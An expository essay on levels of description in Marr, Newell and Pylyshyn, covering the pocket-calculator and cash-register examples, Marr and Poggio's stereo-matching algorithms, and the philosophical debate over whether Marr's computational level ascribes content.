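# Levels of description in Marr, Newell and Pylyshyn

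## What a level of description is

A level of description is a vocabulary and a set of laws for describing a system and explaining its behaviour, and many systems have more than one. A physicist can treat the gas in a bottle as many particles, each with its own position and velocity, or as one body with a temperature, a pressure and a density. Both accounts are true of the same gas, and finding the pressure does not require solving an equation for every particle. David Marr's *Vision* (1982), a neuroscientist's book on how the brain sees, uses this example to introduce harder cases. Marr thought that fully understanding a nervous system, or even a large computer program, would take several kinds of explanation at different levels. These explanations would have to fit together in principle, even if tracing every link between them was impractical.

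Between 1976 and 1990, Marr, Allen Newell and Zenon Pylyshyn each argued that a system that processes information needs several descriptions at once. Newell was a computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and Pylyshyn was a psychologist and computer scientist. Each of the three put a description of what the system computes, knows or represents at the top of his scheme. A gas has no such description. Its temperature is a property of the gas itself, but if we describe a person as believing that a talk starts at four, we refer to a talk, which is outside the person and may not even exist.

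### One sum in four vocabularies

Someone presses 2, +, 3 and = on a pocket calculator, and a 5 appears in the display.

An electrical engineer can describe the whole episode in volts. Each key press closes a contact and raises the voltage on certain wires. Transistors connected to those wires begin to conduct and pull other wires up or down, until the circuit settles with a voltage across five of the seven bars that make up a position in the display. The engineer can make this account complete without mentioning digits or sums.

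A logic designer ignores most of the electrical detail. Suppose the circuit runs on 3 volts, and the designer counts anything above 2 volts as a 1 and anything below 1 volt as a 0. The designer can then treat the wires as carrying bits, and small groups of transistors as gates that turn some bits into others. Marr noted that pocket calculators usually work in decimal. One common method uses four bits for each decimal digit, so 2 is 0010 and 3 is 0011. An adding circuit adds these two patterns column by column from the right. It outputs a 1 if the column has an odd number of 1s, including any carry from the previous column, and it carries a 1 to the left if the column has at least two. The result of adding 2 and 3 is 0101, the pattern for 5.

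In the vocabulary of numerals, the calculator turns a "2" and a "3" into a "5" by the method children learn at school. It adds the rightmost digits and carries a 1 to the next column if the result is more than nine. Adding 2 and 3 doesn't require a carry, but adding 7 and 5 does. For 7 and 5, the four-bit adder produces 1100, which is not the code for any decimal digit, so the circuit adds a correction of 0110. That leaves 0010 in the column and sends a 1 to the left, which makes "12". A programmer can use the carrying rule without knowing about the correction.

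The remaining vocabulary is about numbers. A numeral is a mark or a pattern, and a number is what the mark or pattern stands for, so 37, XXXVII and the binary 100101 are three numerals for one number. In this vocabulary, the calculator adds two and three. Addition is a mathematical function, a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. It assigns five to the pair two and three in any notation, and would do so even if nobody had ever built a calculator.

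### Function, procedure and device

The calculator example contains a function (addition), a procedure that computes it (the column method) and a device that runs the procedure (the chip with its battery), and each can change without the others changing. A calculator could also find 2 + 3 by counting, starting at 2 and going up by one three times. It would compute the same function by another procedure, and we could detect the difference by timing it. Counting takes three steps for 2 + 3 and three hundred for 2 + 300, while the column method takes one step for each column, however large the digits. A procedure therefore affects behaviour in ways that the function alone does not predict, and psychologists use the same kind of evidence to study people.

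The same algorithm can also run on different devices. Marr pointed out that a child who adds on paper from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the wires and transistors of a cash register. His more unusual example was a working machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to run the standard unbeatable method for tic-tac-toe. In 1977, Marr had already made the point in *Representing Visual Information*, using the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Its mathematical theory is separate from the ways of computing it, whether by a fast algorithm on a digital computer or by parallel methods that use coherent light.

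Philosophers call this multiple realizability, meaning that physically different systems can compute the same function or hold the same content. It limits what the engineer's account can cover. A full description in volts explains this calculator but not the child or the abacus, although all three give five for the same reason.

### Content, representation, reduction and autonomy

Content is what an internal state is about. The pattern 0010 in the calculator's memory is about the number two, and in a brain the content of a state might be an edge in a scene or a fact about the weather. A representation is an internal state or structure that has content and that the system uses. A scratch on the calculator's case might be shaped like a 2, but it represents nothing for the calculator because nothing in the circuit responds to it. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, put the requirement of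 use in terms of programs, saying that a data structure represents something because all the procedures that process it, taken together, transform it in ways that fit that meaning.

The philosopher Frances Egan gives a compact statement of what this comes to for an adding machine. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, pairs types of physical state with numbers. Write *f*(*p*) for the number that goes with the physical state *p*. The device is an adder if, whenever it goes into a state *p*₁ and then into a state *p*₂, this causes it to go into a state *p*₃ such that

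*f*(*p*₃) = *f*(*p*₁) + *f*(*p*₂).

The physical states are the vehicles of representation, and the numbers they represent are their contents. In the example, the voltage pattern for 0010 is a vehicle and the number two is its content.

Reducing one level to another means showing how the things and laws of the upper level arise from those of the lower. A bit reduces to a range of voltages, a gate to an arrangement of transistors, and the carrying rule to a network of gates. Autonomy is the degree to which people can study a level without knowing the levels beneath it. Newell held that a level in a computer is both reducible and autonomous. One can define it on its own terms, so that programmers need not know logic circuits and logic designers need not know electrical ones. One can also define it in terms of the level below. For Newell neither definition is more fundamental, and the two have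 to agree. Reduction in this sense does not make the upper level's vocabulary redundant. In *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (2014), the psychologist Sashank Varma also opposes calls to drop the upper levels for the sake of parsimony, because scientists need them to understand what they are modelling.

Levels are autonomous only to a degree. If a weak battery lets the voltage for a 1 fall below the threshold, the display may show 2 + 3 = 1, and arithmetic can't explain why. Newell accepted this, and treated the levels of a computer as approximations that errors at lower levels can disrupt.

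The step from numerals to numbers differs from the steps below it. An engineer with a probe could point to the bits, gates and numerals inside the machine, but the number two is not there. The pairing *f* links the pattern 0010 to the number, and measuring the circuit would not reveal *f* as another component. So it is harder to say whether arithmetic "reduces" to electronics than whether bits do.

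### The question the three authors faced

A calculator obeys physics at every step. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Why "Computing" Requires Symbols*, conceded that changes in a machine's state have physical causes, "not number-theoretic" ones. What, then, do we gain by also describing the machine as adding?

One gain is scope. An eight-digit calculator accepts a hundred million whole numbers on each side of the plus sign, which makes 10¹⁶ possible additions. The single statement that the answer is the sum, as long as it fits the display, covers all of them. It also covers every other adding machine, including those nobody has designed yet.

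Another is that some questions about a calculator can't be answered, or can't be answered usefully, by describing its voltages. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, his class notes from 1998, Pylyshyn lists questions about calculators that he used to ask his students. Faint printing has an electrical or mechanical explanation. But if logarithms of large numbers take longer than logarithms of small ones, while sums of any size take the same time, the explanation is the method the calculator uses. Marr thought it was no use trying to understand a fast Fourier transform through the transistors of the computer that runs it.

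A calculator with a burnt-out transistor obeys the laws of physics just as a working one does. Its answer is wrong only by comparison with the correct sum, and sums belong to the vocabulary of numbers. Someone who didn't use that vocabulary could report that two calculators behave differently, but not that one of them is broken.

These gains show that the description is useful, but not that it is correct. A sailor may find it convenient to say that the wind wants to go round to the north, even though the wind doesn't want anything. Pylyshyn (1980), in *Computation and cognition*, made the stronger claim that computers and people are both physical systems whose behaviour is "correctly described" as following rules that act on symbolic representations. The calculator example shows why the word "correctly" needs a defence.

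The same machine can be described as multiplying if its states are paired with different numbers. If the state that displays *n* stands for 2ⁿ, then "2" stands for four, "3" for eight and "5" for thirty-two, so when the machine adds 2 and 3 to get 5, it also multiplies four by eight to get thirty-two. Since 2ᵐ × 2ⁿ = 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ, every sum that the machine performs is also a correct multiplication. The machine's causal structure is the same under both interpretations, so if that structure were all that mattered, "it multiplies" would be as good a description as "it adds". Pylyshyn required that every difference in content that matters to a rule have a matching physical difference, and that this physical difference be one that makes the machine behave as it does. This requirement rules out many fanciful interpretations, but not the multiplying one, which also gives each number its own physical state.

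People decide what a calculator's states are about. The manufacturer prints a 2 on a key, and shopkeepers use the machine to total bills. No one has assigned content to the neurons of the visual system in this way, and an account of the mind can hardly appeal to a user who reads off the results, since that user would also have a mind. So anyone who wants to describe a brain in terms of content has to find another basis for that content or argue that the description needs none. The philosopher Oron Shagrir (2006) argues that content helps determine which computation a physical system performs. If he is right, we cannot identify the computation first and then derive the content from it.

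Artificial intelligence researchers of the period did not worry much about this. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the quarrel over whether a mechanism can have purposes ended within the field in the 1940s, when the founders of cybernetics argued that feedback gives a machine a purpose. He added that the quarrel continued outside the field. He was a firm realist about levels, insisting that the levels of a computer system exist in nature and are not just a point of view. He also hypothesized that there is a level defined by knowledge, and he accepted that this could turn out to be false.

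### The texts, 1976 to 1990

The earliest of the texts is a May 1976 memo from MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio (1976) proposed that the central nervous system needs to be understood at four "nearly independent" levels: the nature of a computation, the algorithms for it, the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the hardware. Poggio had started from work with Werner Reichardt on the fly's visual system, which distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and the animal's behaviour. He later recalled that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation, and that Marr was right. Marr kept to four levels in a working paper of August 1976, spoke of two in May 1977, and arrived at the familiar three in *Vision*, where the top level concerns what a system computes and why. Marr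 died on 17 November 1980 (Poggio, 1981, *Marr's Approach to Vision*), before the book was published.

The central hypothesis of Pylyshyn's 1980 article "Computation and Cognition", published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, was that one natural domain of human functioning can be described in purely symbolic or algorithmic terms. He extended the argument in a 1984 book of the same name, where the top level is semantic and explains behaviour by what the system's states represent.

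Newell gave the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Stanford on 19 August 1980. He described a new level, above that of programs and data structures, at which an agent has only knowledge, goals and actions. The address was published in *AI Magazine* in 1981 and in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982, so later writers give it either date. Newell thanked Pylyshyn, among others, for comments on the draft, so the resemblance between their schemes is not wholly a coincidence. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell made the levels part of a plan for one theory of the whole mind.

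McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, observed that a division into three levels had become commonplace in the foundations of cognitive science, under several sets of names, but argued that there was something misleading about it.

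## Marr's three levels

Marr defined each of his levels by the questions that belong to it. The computational level concerns the goal of a computation, why that goal suits the task, and the logic of the strategy for reaching it. The algorithmic level concerns how to represent the input and output, and which algorithm turns the input into the output. The implementational level concerns how a physical device can realize the representation and the algorithm. Marr held that completely understanding an information-processing device requires answering the questions at all three levels.

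The pocket calculator's function, procedure and device correspond to Marr's three levels, in that order. For Marr, an account at the top level must identify the function and also show why it is the right one for the task. Philosophers still disagree about whether such an account specifies what the system's states represent.

### From four levels to three

In their memo of May 1976, Marr and Poggio put a level of mechanisms between the algorithm and the hardware. In his working paper of that August, Marr assigned to this level adders, multipliers, and memories that find an item by its address or by its content. Transistors, diodes, neurons and synapses belong to the hardware below. Which algorithm someone uses to compute a Fourier transform, for example, depends on whether they have fast digital memory or a laser and photographic plates. The problem determines the computation, the hardware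 largely determines the mechanisms, and the algorithm has to suit both.

In the same paper, Marr admitted that the distinction between algorithms and mechanisms was "rather subtle", because each can tightly constrain the other. *Vision* has no separate level for mechanisms. Its lowest level covers the whole physical device, including both adders and transistors, and its middle level includes the choice of a representation, which was not in the earlier list of four levels.

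Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, traced the scheme back to his work with Reichardt on how flies steer. They had classified the algorithms behind the steering by the kind of interaction between inputs that each one needs. Detecting movement, for example, needs only interactions between pairs of inputs. The classification suggested that movement and position might depend on separate neural structures. As early support, Marr's working paper reports that the two computations seemed to use different receptor cells in the eye, and that some mutant fruit flies responded normally to movement but had a disturbed response to position.

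Marr gave his reason for replacing Poggio and Reichardt's level of behaviour with one of computation in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*. He complained that neurophysiology and the experimental study of perception describe how cells and people behave without explaining it. A full record of a fly's turns, for example, would not show what problem the turning solves. Poggio recalled that the change nearly lost two points he and Reichardt had insisted on, that researchers should study all the levels at the same time and that findings at a higher level help them ask better questions about lower ones. Poggio's 2012 paper tries to restore these links between levels and adds levels for learning and evolution.

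### Why a cash register adds

Marr's simplest example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. What it computes is addition. To explain why it adds prices and doesn't, say, multiply them, Marr turned to what people expect of a bill:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with an item costs the same as buying the item.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
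- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
- Someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund has spent nothing.

If *a* ∘ *b* is the result of combining two prices by some operation, the rules are 0 ∘ *a* = *a*, *a* ∘ *b* = *b* ∘ *a*, (*a* ∘ *b*) ∘ *c* = *a* ∘ (*b* ∘ *c*), and *a* ∘ (−*a*) = 0. Multiplication breaks the first rule because 0 × 3 is 0, so a customer who picked up a free leaflet with a $3 loaf would pay nothing. Charging only for the most expensive item in the basket would satisfy the first three rules but break the last, because no refund could bring a $4 bill back to zero.

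Marr said it is a theorem that these rules define addition, which is slightly too strong. A register that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would satisfy all four rules, yet charge about $4.50 for a $3 item and a $4 item together. The everyday rule that a one-cent item raises the bill by one cent excludes such a register. A price of *n* cents is then equivalent to *n* one-cent items, and by the rule about piles the total has to be the ordinary sum.

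With that repair, the argument derives a single function from facts about buying and selling, as Marr wanted, without mentioning numerals or wires. He called the whole argument the computational theory of the cash register. The "why" half of the theory depends on the constraints, as *Content individuation in Marr's theory of vision* also emphasizes. These come from the conventions of trade in this example and from the physical world in vision.

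The algorithmic level involves two linked choices, a notation and an algorithm that uses it. Any notation makes some information easy to get at and the rest harder. The decimal numeral 37 breaks the number into powers of ten, so decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and harder to see whether it is a power of two. In binary, the reverse is true. Multiplying is much easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones. Several algorithms may work with the same notation, and an engineer may accept a slightly slower one because it copes better with small errors in the data.

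### The problem of matching two images

Each eye sees a scene from a slightly different place, so objects at different depths have different relative positions in the two images. This difference in position is called disparity, and the brain uses it to judge depth. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, divided measuring disparity into three steps: choosing a location on a surface in one image, finding the same location in the other image, and measuring the disparity.

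Finding the same location in both images is the hard part. If each eye sees four identical dots in a row, any dot in the left eye's image could match any dot in the right eye's. Only four of these sixteen possible matches are correct. Yet people can solve much harder cases. The vision researcher Bela Julesz used a computer to fill a square with random black and white cells, then made a copy with a central patch shifted slightly. Each picture alone looks like noise. When someone views one with each eye, the patch appears to float in front of its background, so people can match the images without recognizing any object in them.

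The images alone don't settle which matches are correct. Poggio explained in 1981 that general knowledge of the physical world can make such an underdetermined problem solvable. Marr and Poggio relied on two physical facts. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time. And matter comes in cohesive objects, whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. In *Vision*, Marr derived three rules for matching from these facts:

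- Compatibility: two marks can match only if the same physical marking could have produced both. In a picture of black dots, black matches only black.
- Uniqueness: a mark in one image almost always matches no more than one mark in the other.
- Continuity: disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, because the edges of objects take up only a small part of an image.

The uniqueness rule needs the word "almost" because two marks can lie on one line of sight from the left eye and still be separately visible to the right eye. *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited* connects the rule to the opacity of most surfaces, and argues that the designer of any stereo system has to balance a constraint's effectiveness against its flexibility.

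Correct matches generally obey the rules, but Marr also needed to show that matches which obey the rules are correct. He did this by comparing the density of matches at correct and wrong disparities. Suppose dots cover a tenth of the positions in each image. At the correct disparity every dot has its partner, so a tenth of the positions contain a match. At a wrong disparity, a match occurs only when two unrelated dots coincide, which happens at about one position in a hundred. A patch of a thousand positions will therefore have about a hundred matches at the correct disparity and ten at any other. If disparity changes slowly enough for such patches to exist, the rules select the correct matches. Marr wanted a dot density of at least about 2 per cent, and he acknowledged that he had left out some subtleties.

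### The cooperative algorithm by hand

The 1976 algorithm turns the rules into a network. Each possible match has its own cell, which is on (1) if the network currently accepts the match and off (0) if it does not. Cells on the same line of sight from either eye inhibit one another, which implements uniqueness. Nearby cells with the same disparity excite one another, which implements continuity. At the start, every possible match is on, including the false ones, and then all the cells update together by the rule

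*C*ₙ₊₁ = σ(*S*ₙ − ε*O*ₙ + *C*₀).

Here *C*ₙ is the state of a cell after *n* updates, *S*ₙ is the number of cells that are on in its excitatory neighbourhood, and *O*ₙ is the number on in its inhibitory neighbourhood. The constant ε sets the strength of inhibition, and *C*₀ is the cell's initial state. In the simplest version, the function σ gives 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

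A small example has four adjacent dots on a flat surface, at positions 1 to 4 in both eyes. Allowing only disparities of 0 and 1 gives seven possible matches. Each cell receives excitation from its immediate neighbours at the same disparity, and ε and the threshold are both 1. In the table, "2–3" means that the second dot in the left eye matches the third in the right, and each sum is excitation minus inhibition plus the initial state.

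| Match | Disparity | First update | State | Second update | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 0 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | on | 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 | on |
| 2–2 | 0 | 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 | on | 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 | on |
| 3–3 | 0 | 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 | on | 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 | on |
| 4–4 | 0 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | on | 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 | on |
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 | off | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 | off |
| 2–3 | 1 | 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 | on | 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 | off |
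| 3–4 | 1 | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 | off | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 | off |

The false match 2–3 survives the first update because it has a false neighbour on each side. Both neighbours go off in that update, so 2–3 has no support at the second and goes off too. A third update changes nothing. The four correct matches remain, although no cell ever has information about the whole row.

The real network used larger, two-dimensional neighbourhoods. On a stereogram with dots at half the positions, it reached the correct arrangement of surfaces by the fourteenth update. With a threshold that adjusted to the amount of activity, it could solve stereograms with a dot density of only 5 per cent, and it filled in the blank areas between the dots.

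Marr thought that most rival stereo algorithms of the time failed because nobody had worked out what they should compute. Dev's 1975 algorithm had inhibition along lines pointing straight out from the viewer, which amounts to assuming that there is only one surface in any direction. But someone looking into a shallow lake sees both the surface of the water and the bottom. The correct rule is that each visible marking is on one or the other. Someone who looked only at the network's wiring would have no reason to prefer one pattern of inhibition to another.

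### The same problem, other steps

The cooperative algorithm solved the problem, but Marr came to think people solve it another way. The algorithm doesn't need eye movements, but people whose eyes are held still can fuse only a narrow range of disparities, about 6 to 18 minutes of arc, and see very little depth. People can also fuse a pair of images when one is badly out of focus, and can fuse the coarse pattern in a pair whose fine detail conflicts.

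A 1967 experiment by Fender and Julesz had originally made a cooperative process look likely. They held images steady on the retina and found that, once people had fused them, the images could drift apart by about two degrees before fusion broke, but had to be brought back to within 6 to 14 minutes of arc to restore it. Cooperative networks show this kind of dependence on the past. Marr later pointed out that matching works only over less than 20 minutes of arc, so a lag of two degrees probably comes from a memory that stores the results of matching.

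*A Theory of Human Stereo Vision* (Marr and Poggio, 1977) proposes an algorithm that matches the two eyes' images from coarse detail to fine. It filters each image at several scales and marks the zero-crossings, the points where the filtered signal changes sign, which indicate sharp changes of brightness. A coarse filter leaves few, widely spaced marks. In a pure wave, for example, rising zero-crossings are one wavelength apart, so a search over a shorter range can find only one candidate. The algorithm matches these coarse marks first. The resulting rough depths guide the eyes' turning movements, which bring the finer marks close enough together to match. The algorithm stores the results in what Marr called the 2½-D sketch, a map of the depth and orientation of the visible surfaces from the viewer's position.

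The cooperative network starts with all the false matches and removes them, while the later algorithm mostly avoids them. Eric Grimson wrote a program to run the later algorithm, using three sizes of filter. On a stereogram with half its positions filled, the program mismatched fewer than one point in a thousand, all at the border of the central square. In *Computational Experiments with a Feature Based Stereo Algorithm*, Grimson (1984) reported that he had modified the program after further experiments on human vision and tests on natural images.

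According to Marr, both algorithms had the same computational theory, and the difference between them showed up in experiments on perception. He thought such experiments bear most directly on the algorithmic level, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Unlike the first algorithm, the second also predicted a definite relation between the width of the filters, which an experimenter can measure by testing one eye, and the range of disparities that two eyes can fuse.

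### Why neurons were not enough

Marr had not always given the top level this importance. In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists found single cells that responded to surprisingly specific things. Some cells in a frog's retina respond best to a small, dark, moving disc, and a frog that sees such a disc will often jump and snap at it. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow concluded that a description of what single nerve cells do, and of how they influence one another, is complete enough for understanding how the nervous system functions. Marr had shared the excitement about single cells. His 1969 theory treated the cerebellum as a memory for learning motor skills, in which each of 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns.

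The theory came to disappoint Marr because, even if it was correct, it didn't explain how to program a mechanical arm. He had the same complaint about the cells that respond to hands, which Gross and colleagues had reported in 1972. Finding such a cell shows that it exists, but not why the brain has one or how to build one from simpler cells. Marr's test was whether a finding would let someone write a program to do the same job. By that test, even edge detection was not understood. When researchers at MIT and elsewhere tried to program computers to find edges, texture produced many spurious ones, and real ones faded out along their length.

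Marr's best-known comparison is with flight. Someone who studies only feathers will never understand how birds fly, because the shape of a feather makes sense only in the light of aerodynamics. Similarly, some cells in the retina respond to light in a small circular area, with one effect at the centre and the opposite effect around it. Their wiring explains how they produce this response, but Marr needed the mathematics of filtering an image to explain why it is useful.

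Marr agreed with Barlow that nothing else in the head watches the neurons, so perception depends on them alone, but he objected that Barlow's formula left out the computational level. He also thought that findings about neurons were relevant. The 1976 network implied that the brain should have many kinds of cell, each sharply tuned to a different disparity, and Marr and Poggio said that only physiology could settle whether it does. By the time of *Vision*, physiologists had reported roughly three classes, for near, far and almost zero disparities, and Marr counted this against the network. The number of classes was relevant to the theory only because the algorithm had predicted many more.

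### What "loosely related" means

Marr wrote that the levels are coupled, "but only loosely". What a system has to compute and the hardware it runs on both influence the choice of algorithm but do not determine it. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while the computers of his day had about as many connections as gates. Highly parallel algorithms therefore suit a brain better, but many parallel algorithms may exist for the same function.

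Some facts about perception can therefore be explained at only one or two of the levels. The afterimage from staring at a light bulb is mainly a matter of physical mechanism. So is the fact that a mixture of three primary colours can match any colour, since people have three types of cone cell. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two positions. Part of the explanation must be a neural network with two stable states, but Marr thought few people would accept an explanation that didn't also mention that the flat drawing has two equally plausible interpretations in three dimensions.

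Marr used the same reasoning against the common objection that brains can't be compared with computers because brains work in parallel and computers work step by step. This is a difference between algorithms, and any parallel program can be rewritten as a serial one. This difference therefore gives no reason to think that a computer couldn't perform the same tasks as a brain, though it might take much longer.

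### Problems without a clean theory

Marr accepted that some processes might not have a computational theory like those of addition and stereo vision. He called such theories Type 1, and used Type 2 for cases in which many processes act at once and no description of their interaction is simpler than the interaction itself. His example in *Vision* is the folding of a chain of amino acids into a protein, where too many influences matter for anyone to neglect most of them. He expected his approach to fail for systems of this kind, which don't divide into modules that people can study separately. In the dialogue that ends the book, his imaginary questioner adds that a process that needs conscious help to run smoothly may have no clean theory either.

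It can be hard to tell in advance which kind of problem one has, and Marr thought that researchers in artificial intelligence had often not asked. They would write a program that performed a task by various tricks and treat the program as a theory of the task. Often the only way to find out whether it could handle a new case was to run it.

Marr regarded Noam Chomsky's grammar as a true computational theory, because it specifies the structure of an English sentence and leaves open how a listener finds it. The computer scientist Terry Winograd had objected that nobody could run the grammar in reverse to analyse sentences. Marr thought this objection confused the computational and algorithmic levels, since finding an algorithm for a theory is a separate job from stating the theory. Some of his colleagues replied that syntax isn't a module at all, because the meaning of a sentence affects how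 people parse it. Marr thought that syntax and meaning interact in only a few simple ways, and he cited a parser by Mitchell Marcus as evidence. He conceded that there were few hints of what the modules beyond syntax might be, although he was sure that they existed.

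## Does Marr's top level ascribe content?

Marr described vision as a process that starts from images and produces a description of the world that is useful to the viewer. If that claim is part of his theory, the theory ascribes content, because a description is about something. But the claim could also be a way of introducing a theory about what the brain calculates. Marr's definition of the top level, which Varma quotes as "a mapping from one kind of information to another", fits both readings, because the information could be facts about surfaces or only arrays of numbers.

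Philosophers came to this question through a debate about individualism, the view that two physically identical people must also be psychologically identical. The philosopher Tyler Burge rejects this view. In one of his examples, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh, not knowing that arthritis affects only the joints. His physical duplicate lives in a community where people also use the word "arthritis" for a disease of the leg bones. Burge holds that only the first man has a belief about arthritis. In *Individualism and Psychology* (1986), he argued that Marr's theory of vision also makes content depend on a person's surroundings.

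### Burge's argument from the normal environment

In *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, Egan (1991) sets out Burge's argument in seven steps. Steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 are premises, and the others are meant to follow from them.

1. Marr's theory describes visual states in terms of what they represent.
2. It picks out its basic representations by the physical things that normally cause them and to which they normally apply.
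3. So if those physical conditions were regularly different, the representations would have different contents.
4. Different physical conditions, and perhaps different laws of optics, could regularly cause the same changes in a person's eyes and nervous system.
5. In that case the person's visual states would have different contents, although the person's whole physical history might be the same.
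6. The theory classifies some perceptual states by their contents.
7. So individualism is false for the theory of vision.

An example Egan adapted from the philosopher Gabriel Segal illustrates step 4. A mechanism in our visual system has states that correlate with edges, the places where one surface stops and another begins. On another planet, light behaves so differently that the states of an exact copy of the mechanism correlate with shadows. Tracking shadows helps the creatures there see where things are. By Burge's argument, our mechanism represents edges and the copy represents shadows.

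Burge supported step 2 with examples from Marr's theory. One shows how general assumptions about the physical world constrain the choice of basic elements in the primal sketch, the first representation computed from the image. For step 3 Burge also cited Marr's rules for stereo matching, and he took Marr's explanations to assume that viewers are well enough adapted to their surroundings to get true information under normal conditions.

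The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that sciences classify things by their causal powers, which physical duplicates share. He imagined calling every particle in the universe an H-particle while a certain dime lay heads up, and a T-particle while it lay tails up. Turning over the dime would then change every particle's type, but a physics that used this distinction would be mad. Egan disagrees with Burge about Marr, but she also rejects Fodor's objection. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by their origins, and biologists would count an animal exactly like a pterodactyl but with different ancestors as a new species. The H-particle distinction is bad because it explains nothing. A classification that depends on the environment is therefore legitimate in principle, but it has to explain something about vision.

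### Segal's narrower contents

In *Seeing What Is Not There* (1989), Segal denies step 2. He thinks what a state represents depends closely on how the next stage of processing uses it. If later stages treat the state the same way whether an edge or a shadow caused it, a theorist has no reason to choose "edge" as its content over something more general. The mechanism and its copy can then share one content that covers both cases. Philosophers call a content narrow if physical duplicates must share it, and wide if it depends partly on the environment.

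Egan calls the shared content in her version of the example "edgedow" and argues that it is still wide. It covers our planet and the other one, but something else might regularly cause the same states on a third. A content that covered every possible planet would have to list every possible normal cause. Egan doubts that such a content could explain anything about later processing that an uninterpreted property of the image could not explain as well. Segal can answer Burge's argument for any two given environments, but only by giving up the familiar contents, such as edges and surfaces, that made Marr's theory look like a theory of seeing.

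### A function with a gloss

Egan's own objection is to step 1. Burge thought it evident that Marr's top level describes states by what they represent, since Marr's account of it is full of such descriptions. Egan replies that a scientist's exposition of a theory can contain things that are not part of the theory. For example, Niels Bohr explained his theory of the atom through familiar notions, and James Clerk Maxwell pictured lines of electrical force as liquid flowing through tubes.

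Egan's main evidence in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (1992) is Marr's account of the retina. She points to a page of *Vision* that places a cross-section of the retina below the formula for what it computes, ∇²*G* ∗ *I*(*x*, *y*). Here *I* is the brightness at each point of the image, *G* is a bell-shaped weighting that blurs the image, ∇² measures how quickly the slope of the brightness is changing, and ∗ means applying the filter ∇²*G* at every point. Marr accepted the formula as an adequate description of what the retina does from an information-processing point of view, though he knew that the retina does much else.

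A row of six brightness values, 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, shows roughly how the filter works. Without the blurring, the filter adds each value's two neighbours and subtracts twice the value itself. The third position gives 10 + 50 − 20 = 40, and the fourth gives 10 + 50 − 100 = −40. The second and fifth positions give 0. The result changes sign between the third and fourth positions, where the brightness jumps. The calculation is only arithmetic on the six numbers, with no reference to light or objects.

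Marr also warned that the "edges" and "bars" in the primal sketch do not individually correspond to physical features of the scene. Zero-crossings from a single filter may correspond to nothing in particular in the world. Zero-crossings from filters of different sizes must coincide before they are likely to mark something physical, such as the boundary of an object or a change in lighting.

Egan concludes that the mathematical function belongs to the theory and that talk of edges and surfaces is an "intentional gloss", which helps readers understand that a mechanism computing this function could be what allows people to see. In her later work, she treats numbers as content the theory needs, because computing a function means having inputs and outputs that stand for its arguments and values. Contents such as edges remain in the gloss, and she thinks theorists choose them partly for convenience.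 She imagines a publisher selling one textbook about edgedows on both planets and losing sales because readers on each planet need an appendix to learn how their own eyes work.

Noam Chomsky goes further, holding that Marr's "representations" are internal structures that represent nothing, and that the theory does not concern their content. Egan objects that this view loses the connection with what the theorist set out to explain, namely how people see what is around them. The gloss preserves that connection, but on her view it adds nothing to the account of the mechanism.

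### Why this function?

For Marr, an account at the top level must also explain why the function is the right one, as he did for the cash register. Shagrir and Bechtel (2014), in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, complain that philosophers have neglected this half of the theory. A formula specifies what the retina computes, but it doesn't explain why the retina computes that function rather than one of the many others that also turn one array of numbers into another.

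Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on computational-level theories*, argues that Marr explains why the visual system computes a particular function by showing that relations inside the system correspond to relations outside it. In the cooperative stereo network, the inhibition between cells for rival matches suits the task because it has the same form as the fact that a mark on a surface is in only one place at a time. Shagrir counts this correspondence as part of the explanation, so on his view a theory that gave only the formula for the function would be incomplete.

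Egan's later view comes close to this. She now counts general facts about the environment as part of the theory, such as the fact that disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere. She and Shagrir still disagree about whether the explanation must also treat the cells as representing things in the environment. Shagrir's matching relations hold between what he calls representing cells and what they represent, while Egan thinks the function and the environmental facts are enough for the explanation. Rumana, in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, calls the account that Shagrir developed with Bechtel a "computational identity account" because it requires mechanism and task to be identical when described abstractly. She proposes that a mechanism can instead suit a task by satisfying constraints.

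Another of Shagrir's objections concerns the mathematics itself. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, he describes an electronic gate whose output voltage is high if at least one of its two inputs is high. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes OR. If low voltage means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the gate computes AND. Shagrir connects the gate to pressure sensors on a mechanical arm. If high voltages indicate pressure on the left or right of the arm's gripping surface, OR explains how the arm moves, but if low voltages indicate pressure, AND explains it.

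The gate is physically the same in both cases, so something outside it must determine which function it computes. Shagrir thinks the content of the voltages does this. He acknowledges that other philosophers appeal instead to the gate's causal connections or to facts about the environment. His example therefore counts against a purely internal account of the function, but it doesn't establish that the function depends on content.

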